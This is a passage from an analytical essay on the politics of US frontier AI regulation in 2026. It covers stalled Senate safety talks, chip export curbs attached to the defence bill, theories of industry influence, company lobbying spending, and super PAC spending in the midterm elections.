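The most serious attempt at a Senate bill in 2026 never reached a vote. Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thune was also involved. Cruz controlled the committee, but he needed Democrats to reach 60 votes on the floor.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company to be able to challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of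 reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and both senators said the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated. Any markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it, "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

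The negotiators never agreed on a bill, so no veto player rejected one. They had little time, with the House due to sit for one week before the election and the Senate for three. Trump's remarks gave them less reason to make painful concessions, since he might have refused to sign the result. Democrats who expected to win in November also had a reason to wait, although we can only guess whether this influenced Klobuchar.

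In November, Cruz said he hoped the new Congress would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He will be in the minority in that Congress. The election gives Democrats control of the agenda and makes it easier to find 60 votes for a stricter bill, but a bill that Cantwell prefers to Cruz's draft may appeal less to Trump.

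### Would a select committee help?

Several Democrats think a new committee would help AI bills advance. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate leaders for one on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on 24 September. In the House, Ted Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders, Solender reports.

Luján blamed the number of committees that AI falls under, including those for national security, energy, communications, financial markets and the workforce, rather than the usual lack of political will. "The challenge is not a lack of congressional interest," he wrote in his letter, which *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) describes. The eight committees waiting for Obernolte and Trahan's draft are some evidence for his view.

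The committee Luján proposed would hold hearings, coordinate work and make recommendations. It would "complement, not displace" the existing committees, so bills would presumably still go through them. A committee with power to write AI bills would help sponsors more, because one chair would decide what several chairs decide now.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, pressed both Schumer and Van Hollen to create a select committee before their leadership contest. WFTV reports that current and incoming chairs were wary of the idea. Ron Wyden, who will take over the Finance Committee, wanted "to see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse the proposal. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

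In December 2025, Jeffries set up a House Democratic commission on AI. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, became co-chairs because they held those posts (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). This kept the committees involved, but a party commission cannot send a bill to the floor.

### The defence bill

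Restrictions on selling AI chips to China have moved much faster than rules for AI developers. Sponsors of the chip restrictions are trying to pass them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would try to stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including by foreign companies. Members of Congress had been trying to attach all three measures since July, when China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

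On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. At the time, congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

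Attaching a frontier AI rule to the defence bill makes the rule harder to veto, because the president would have to reject the rest of the bill too. Suppose the rule is at 4, the status quo is at 2 and the president's preferred policy is at 1. On its own, the rule would leave him two steps worse off than the status quo, so he would veto it. He would sign the package if he valued the rest of the defence bill at more than two steps. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution makes this argument about the chip measures in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran, so West thinks he will have to accept almost anything in the bill.

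A recent precedent is the previous defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It put into law restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But a president can still veto the defence bill. Trump did so in December 2020, and it became law only because Congress had the votes to override him.

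Scott could have kept the chip measures out of the defence bill's final text, so a committee chair has something close to a veto. The bill is also subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule. On 14 July, Democrats stopped debate on it from starting because of disagreements over Iran and the level of spending, in a 50 to 46 vote (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

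Rules for frontier developers could not necessarily pass the same way. The people who could block chip restrictions are already fairly close to supporting them. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding them, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The House version of the defence bill did include a programme for reporting AI incidents, but it covers the Defense Department's own systems. A duty on OpenAI or Google would need the consent of leaders who have so far opposed one.

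### What the list of vetoes leaves out

The chip measures also expose a weakness in the theory. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the Gain AI Act to the defence bill. It would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips before Nvidia could export them. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. A year later, with the same Congress, Speaker and president, Banks is close to succeeding with AI Overwatch, which would go further by banning some sales outright.

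The list of veto players barely changed, so it cannot explain the difference. Their positions changed after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an election that Republicans lost badly. Tsebelis takes ideal points as given and asks what can pass, but does not try to explain why a president stands at 1 rather than 4. Trump's decision in May to postpone his own executive order raises the same problem, because no other veto player was involved and what matters is who persuaded him.

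Another objection is that members who care little about frontier AI can use the expected veto as an excuse. They can say that Trump would never sign a bill, and nobody can test that claim until one reaches him. The theory also assumes that players care only about policy, but parties care about elections too. Democrats could deliberately send Trump a bill far outside the win set and campaign on his veto. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, in which Democrats have to show they can deliver on AI safety. That pressure could lead the party to accept a modest law or to provoke a veto.

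The next defence bill will be more informative than promised investigations about whether members of Congress are serious about regulating frontier AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is tracking dozens of these promises, and Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January without the president's approval. But hearings bring publicity and carry little political risk for members. Democrats will control both chambers when Congress writes the defence bill in 2027, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block a rule attached to it. If Democrats try to attach a rule for frontier developers and Republicans keep it out, the veto-player account will look strong. If Democrats never try, it will be harder to believe that only Trump's veto was stopping them.

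## How does the AI industry shape the rules it faces?

When Trump postponed his executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026, most journalists who covered the story pointed to the technology industry.

Theories of how companies influence their own regulation are much older than AI. They differ on whether companies mainly want to stop rules or write them, and on when companies fail to get their way.

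### Olson's argument in numbers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will usually out-organise a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule on safety audits would cost five AI developers $20 million a year each and be worth $3 a year to each of 100 million households. The rule would cost $100 million a year and bring $300 million in benefits, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose a $1 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. A single developer could expect to save $2 million a year, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

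An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $30 million to the households as a group, but only 30 cents to each household, whether or not that household contributed. A household that gave $1 would raise the rule's chance of passing by one ten-millionth, which is worth far less than a cent to it.

Higher stakes don't solve this problem. A household would need to have $10 million at stake in the rule to break even on contributing one dollar, so people may fail to organise even against a danger they take very seriously.

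Large groups sometimes organise, often because an organisation offers its members something they want besides lobbying. AARP, which represents older Americans and gives them discounts, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, partly on age discrimination by AI hiring tools. Google spent $3 million in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). No comparable membership organisation exists for people worried about frontier models.

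### Why a company might want regulation

Olson's example assumes that developers oppose the rule. The economist George Stigler suggested in 1971 that an industry might welcome regulation. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A licence requirement, for instance, keeps out competitors who cannot afford one. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry.

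In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Olson and Stigler to argue against special laws for AI. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather leave most disputes to general law and the courts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulators can be captured without corruption, and that lawyers, health-care providers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, might also want to steer a central AI regulator.

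The American record fits Stigler poorly so far. Congress never created the licences that OpenAI asked for in 2023, and most frontier bills since then put the burden on the largest developers, which is the reverse of a barrier to entry. Stigler's warning may apply better if a regulator is created.

### Wilson's four types

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a regulation depend on who expects to gain from it and who expects to lose. Each group can be small and concentrated or large and diffuse, which gives four types of politics. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

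| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: copyright rules that set AI developers against record companies | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory audits of frontier models |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: household electricity bills that cover some of the costs of data centres | Majoritarian politics: a ban on election deepfakes |

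Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest type for reformers, because their opponents are organised and the people who would benefit are not. Wilson thought such laws could still pass if a policy entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of the unorganised public, skilfully used a scandal or crisis. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Wilson's theory therefore allows that the companies can lose, unlike Olson's argument on its own.

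The types depend on how people see the costs, and companies can try to change that perception. A developer is unlikely to win much sympathy by complaining about its own audit bill, but if it persuades people that audits would slow the American economy and help China, the cost will seem to fall on everyone.

### Culpepper on quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how several European countries and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. He argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted because few voters were paying attention. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise and left the details to informal committees. Once voters began paying attention to an issue, politicians could win votes by opposing business, and business influence fell.

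If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best on technical details, such as how many days the government gets with a model, and worst on subjects that voters follow. The chip export restrictions would cost Nvidia a great deal, so they are a better test of this than the deepfake bans. Nvidia's lobbying helped defeat the Gain AI Act in 2025, but a year later, after the spy scandal, Congress was close to adopting tougher restrictions.

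Nvidia had not become less active in Washington. It had just reported its largest quarterly lobbying bill.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must disclose their spending every quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the disclosed figures for July to September, the latest available. Quartz (2026) reported second-quarter totals for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) published first-quarter figures.

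| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | About $1.4 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia's second-quarter figure is calculated from Infobae's report that its spending then rose by 53.5%. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million for July to September, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting, but that does not really explain how the total can exceed the sum of the filings, so $5.79 million is the safer figure.

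AI lobbying has grown fast. Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023 and reported spending at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

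Campaigners often count lobbyists instead of dollars. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against money in politics, found that six large technology companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The larger number is a poor measure of opposition to safety rules because it covers lobbying on any AI issue. In 2023, the organisations that listed AI in their lobbying filings included Coca-Cola, the main sports leagues and a record industry association.

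Lobbying filings cannot support the claim that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill does not have to say whether it supports the bill, and that spending does not show that the company got its way. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company has publicly backed outside assessment of developers.

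AI companies also lobby for government support, not only against rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were working just as hard for a government industrial policy that supports them (reported in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)). In Wilson's terms, lobbying for such a policy would be client politics.

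These are small sums for a company like Nvidia, which is worth about $6 trillion. Companies may spend so little because lobbying achieves little, or because it works so well that they don't need to spend more. The filings are also incomplete. They leave out donations to super PACs, and federal law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who phones the president once would not qualify.

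### Who supplies the expertise?

Members of Congress cannot examine a frontier model themselves, so they depend on people who can, and many of those people work for the developers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Federal testers have also depended on developers. A former official told CyberScoop that earlier government evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

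For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten named influence over academic research, nine named information management, seven named the industry's high status, and seven named its influence over the media.

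These numbers show which channels experts worry about, but they cannot show that agenda-setting changes more laws than lobbying does, because Wei and colleagues did not trace particular decisions. They propose, among other remedies, independent funding for AI research and more technical staff in government, which would reduce officials' reliance on the companies.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, catalogues 249 instances of what it classes as capture. Influence over ideas and information was among the most common types, as was "elusion of law", which covers both breaking the law and reading it in contentious ways. The count therefore depends on a definition that may include lawful conduct, such as a disputed reading of copyright law that turns out to be correct. The paper's list of the usual justifications is more useful. It includes the claims that regulation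 stifles innovation and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating, and Trump used both when he postponed his order.

Companies can also supply expertise through written comments. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone may comment, and the agency has to consider the comments before it issues a final rule. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand. They also compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

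Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations relied more on laws and government documents than the firms they represent did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them.

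Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just 38 organisations, including universities and campaign groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a route to information capture. That seems right, but it is weak evidence that the industry lacks influence. Counting citations does not show whether officials believed them, and a technical report on a company's own website may be counted as a website rather than as research. Agencies also often acknowledge comments without acting on them. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, Love found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company with better ways to reach decision makers also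 has little reason to include many citations in its comments.

### Governments need the investment

Companies can influence a government without contacting it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that elected leaders depend on growth and jobs, which depend on what private companies choose to invest. Leaders therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment.

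This kind of influence is very hard to measure because it doesn't require meetings or filings that could be counted. It is plausible that AI companies have it in 2026. Trump came close to saying so when he explained the postponement by pointing to AI's role in the American economy, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper that summarised the Washington Post's reporting.

### The order Trump postponed

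White House officials spent months on the order and consulted a range of industry executives. The draft included a voluntary 90-day review, during which the National Security Agency would have run classified tests. The Treasury would have helped companies share information about software vulnerabilities.

A clause in the draft ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) found only one mandatory provision, aimed at users, which required the attorney general to enforce existing law against people who use AI to break into computers. The companies already had what mattered most to them, a voluntary system, before anyone phoned Trump.

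David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, heard about the draft from three officials earlier that week. He indicated that he could accept it but wanted a shorter review. Late on Wednesday 20 May he began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff, according to Politico reporting in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Some of the executives invited to the ceremony were already on their way to Washington when an email told them it was off.

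According to Mint, Sacks argued that the voluntary system would become compulsory in practice, because companies would be afraid to release a model without clearance. He also thought reviews could delay even small updates, but officials said the order did not cover those. When he warned that a future president might use the system harshly, officials answered that this order would not bind a future president anyway. That is a good reply, since Trump himself had scrapped Biden's order. Sacks's point about pressure on companies has held up better. In June the government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reported.

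It is less clear who else called. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also urged Trump not to sign. Musk said this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* carries both denials). Both men had reason to deny it, but Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, published in September, names only Sacks. It reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others he had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Wiles was unhappy about the cancellation, so she may have wanted someone to blame, but there is no published denial from Sacks.

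AI companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the review to 14 days.

The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the limit from the original 90 days to 30, about four fifths of the reduction those companies sought when they asked for 14. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still saw the order as a major change for an administration that had mostly left AI developers alone, and it did give the government a review system it had not had before.

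### Lobbying, conviction or China?

Institutional gridlock cannot explain the delay. Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test the models, but Trump could have settled the dispute himself, and his staff had already sent the invitations.

The timing suggests Sacks's call mattered. Officials expected a signing on Thursday, and Trump changed his mind within hours of the call. But Trump already disliked AI regulation, and a similar call to Biden would probably have failed. Sacks also told Trump that long reviews could give China an advantage, and Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He may have taken that argument from Sacks, or Sacks may have chosen it because he knew Trump believed it. Some officials who supported the order were also worried about China, arguing that without reviews it could use newly released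 models to attack American infrastructure.

Whether this counts as lobbying is also debatable, because Sacks was an investor, a recent official and a political ally, and it is hard to say in which role he persuaded Trump. Either way, his call would not appear in the lobbying totals.

### A regulator with industry input

In July the administration considered a more ambitious plan, an independent body that would check the safety of AI models with industry input, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to draw up the proposal after Silicon Valley leaders complained that the government's recent attempts to slow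 new releases were arbitrary, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*.

This is close to Stigler's account, in which companies that face unpredictable officials have good reason to prefer a regulator they can help run. But The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation had also stalled after circulating inside the administration. Since the industry had helped design the body, the delay suggests either that the industry does not always get what it wants from Trump or that powerful companies disliked this idea as well. In September, six powerful companies promised Trump that they would submit to audits by outside firms they would hire themselves.

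## Did campaign money change AI policy in 2026?

AI investors and executives also spend money on elections, much of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates but may not coordinate with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept article based on federal filings, reported that two networks of these committees had spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan. That is more than three times what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending on lobbying from July to September.

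Campaign money could change policy by affecting who gets elected, making sitting members afraid to support regulation, or changing what goes into a bill. The 2026 elections provide some evidence that it affected who got elected, though less than the networks claimed. They provide hardly any evidence that it frightened members or changed the content of bills.

### Leading the Future and Public First

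The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In Sledge's description of the model, donors build a very large fund and use it to punish candidates who want to regulate the industry and reward friendly candidates in both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws.

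Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It wants stronger safeguards and would let states keep their own laws. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic barred spending its gifts on elections, but they can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns.

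The dispute is narrower than whether to regulate AI. Both networks accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Both also hide some donors. Public First's nonprofit does not name its donors, and Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules (complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

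The table combines HR NEWS (2026) on the structure of the networks with a post-election tally from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
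| Candidates elected | 41 or 42 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures add up to $117 million, but a tracker that Stan cites lists only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $117 million probably includes spending that the tracker leaves out, because Public First reported its own total and Leading the Future also paid for ads in the Florida governor's race.

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its tally. In one, the Mississippi Senate race, the group backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The Associated Press called that race for the Democrat, Scott Colom, on 11 November (PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026)). The other race could add at most one win to the tally.

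### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of the time and Public First's 59%. That difference alone is not enough to conclude that Leading the Future spent its money better.

A group can win most of its races without its money having any effect. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats, who each have a 98% chance of winning, and 8 in close races, who each have a 35% chance. It should expect 42 winners even if its money changes nothing. These odds are invented, but NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. It also favored frontrunners. In Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, it supported Senate candidates whom Trump had already endorsed, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A group that spent its money on evenly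 matched races and won 59% of them could have had much more influence, despite a lower win rate.

The bias can also make money look useless or harmful, because donors sometimes rush to save a candidate who is already in trouble. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Most of the money arrived in the final weeks, as her seat began to look vulnerable, and she lost.

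A better test would compare the votes gained by funded and unfunded candidates of the same party, in seats that forecasters rated the same before any money arrived. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a page of the tracker, records whether each network got the result it wanted and how the Cook Political Report rated the seat. But the ratings date from late October, months after most of the spending, so they may already reflect its effects.

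Any estimate of the effect of campaign money also has to account for the party swing, since Republicans lost across the country in November. Other big spenders lost too. Fairshake spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he won.

Money is more likely to decide primaries, where voters cannot go by party and often don't know the candidates. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican House primary in Montana by 30 points, blamed $877,000 of ads from a super PAC in Leading the Future's network. But his opponent, Aaron Flint, also had Trump's endorsement, and 30 points is a lot to attribute to advertising. Flint then lost in November, in a district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described as reliably Republican.

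### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its first target. On 10 December, the network announced its first ads of the midterms, which ran in his district and one Texas district (Leading the Future, 2025).

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, eventually spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, or $13.2 million according to a count of federal filings cited by HR NEWS. In the last week, its Democratic arm bought television, newspaper and digital ads almost daily, as well as a $3,330 billboard truck (Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists each purchase).

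Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg had 11%.

AI groups therefore spent nearly twice as much for Bores as against him, and he still lost. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Including that money, Lasher's side slightly outspent Bores's. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, so he might well have won without help from the AI industry.

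Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because he could run as the candidate the AI industry feared. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores had reason to say this after losing, but what Leading the Future's donors did later gives his claim some support. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

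Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, it only helped replace one supporter with another.

### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Two other state legislators who had written AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, made that work central to his campaign and won the state's 8th district from a Republican.

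These victories show that a politician can regulate AI companies and still get elected to Congress. They are weak evidence that Public First's money got Wiener and Rutinel elected. Rutinel won in a year when Democrats were taking Republican seats in much of the country, and Bores, the candidate the network spent the most on, lost. The three candidates also ran against different opponents in very different districts, so we can't infer much about the money's effect from their results.

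### Leaving the contested races

Both networks mostly withdrew after the primaries. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future was not short of money, as it still had $34 million at that point. It spent a little more in the final week and finished with just over $20 million.

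This looks like good evidence for Culpepper's argument that business loses influence once voters pay attention. Anger about data centres grew during the year, and Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The networks' ads also suggest that they preferred not to discuss AI. Leading the Future was funding both American Mission and Think Big. An American Mission ad praised a House candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a review of more than 300 ad campaigns, found that Think Big's ads in Utah praised Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA".

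However, Public First also held back, even though it wanted stricter rules, which an angry public might be expected to like. Voters' hostility to light regulation can't explain that decision, though embarrassment over the group's link to Anthropic may. According to UA.News, Leading the Future also said it held back because it thought primaries were a better place to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI policy.

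Culpepper's argument is also about influence over rules, which a group can keep while spending less on visible races. Someone who wins a safe seat will be in Congress in January and may stay for decades. If Leading the Future was buying goodwill from such people, it was practising quiet politics rather than withdrawing from politics.

The South Carolina race fits Culpepper's argument better. Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Carson of Public First concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He may be right about data centres, but the issue there was largely electricity bills, not frontier models.

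Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the broader claim that the members who most favoured AI were the most likely to lose. It classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the time of publication as AI "boosters", but it doesn't report what share of the House Republicans who won were boosters. If that share was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

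### Did the money frighten sitting members?

Molly White, who runs the spending tracker, said before the Bores primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet on AI safety (the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

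A threat of this kind can work without much spending. The $20 million Leading the Future has left would pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, but nobody knows who the next two targets would be. Suppose 20 members are prominent enough on AI to be plausible targets, and an attack would cut a target's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Each member then has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked, which lowers their chance of re-election by one point on average. That is a small risk, but it may be enough to deter a member from sponsoring a bill that probably won't pass.

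Members also have to fear voters. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects them to be "much more frightened" of taking the unpopular side than of pro-AI spending. His view looks more plausible since the midterms than it did in June, just after Bores lost.

All three are opinions from critics of the industry, and none measures what members did. Fear is hard to detect because a member who has been scared off doesn't introduce a bill. One could look for it by checking whether, after Leading the Future named its first target, members who faced a primary in 2026 became less willing to co-sponsor AI bills than retiring members were. The FRONTIER Act's short list of co-sponsors is consistent with fear, but equally consistent with members never having heard of the bill.

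### Did it change any bill?

The Leading the Future network backed Jay Obernolte in his June primary, and the preemption clause in his FRONTIER Act is close to what the network wants. But the network said it was supporting "proven legislative champions" who had already shown leadership on AI, so its support for Obernolte is poor evidence that money changed his bill.

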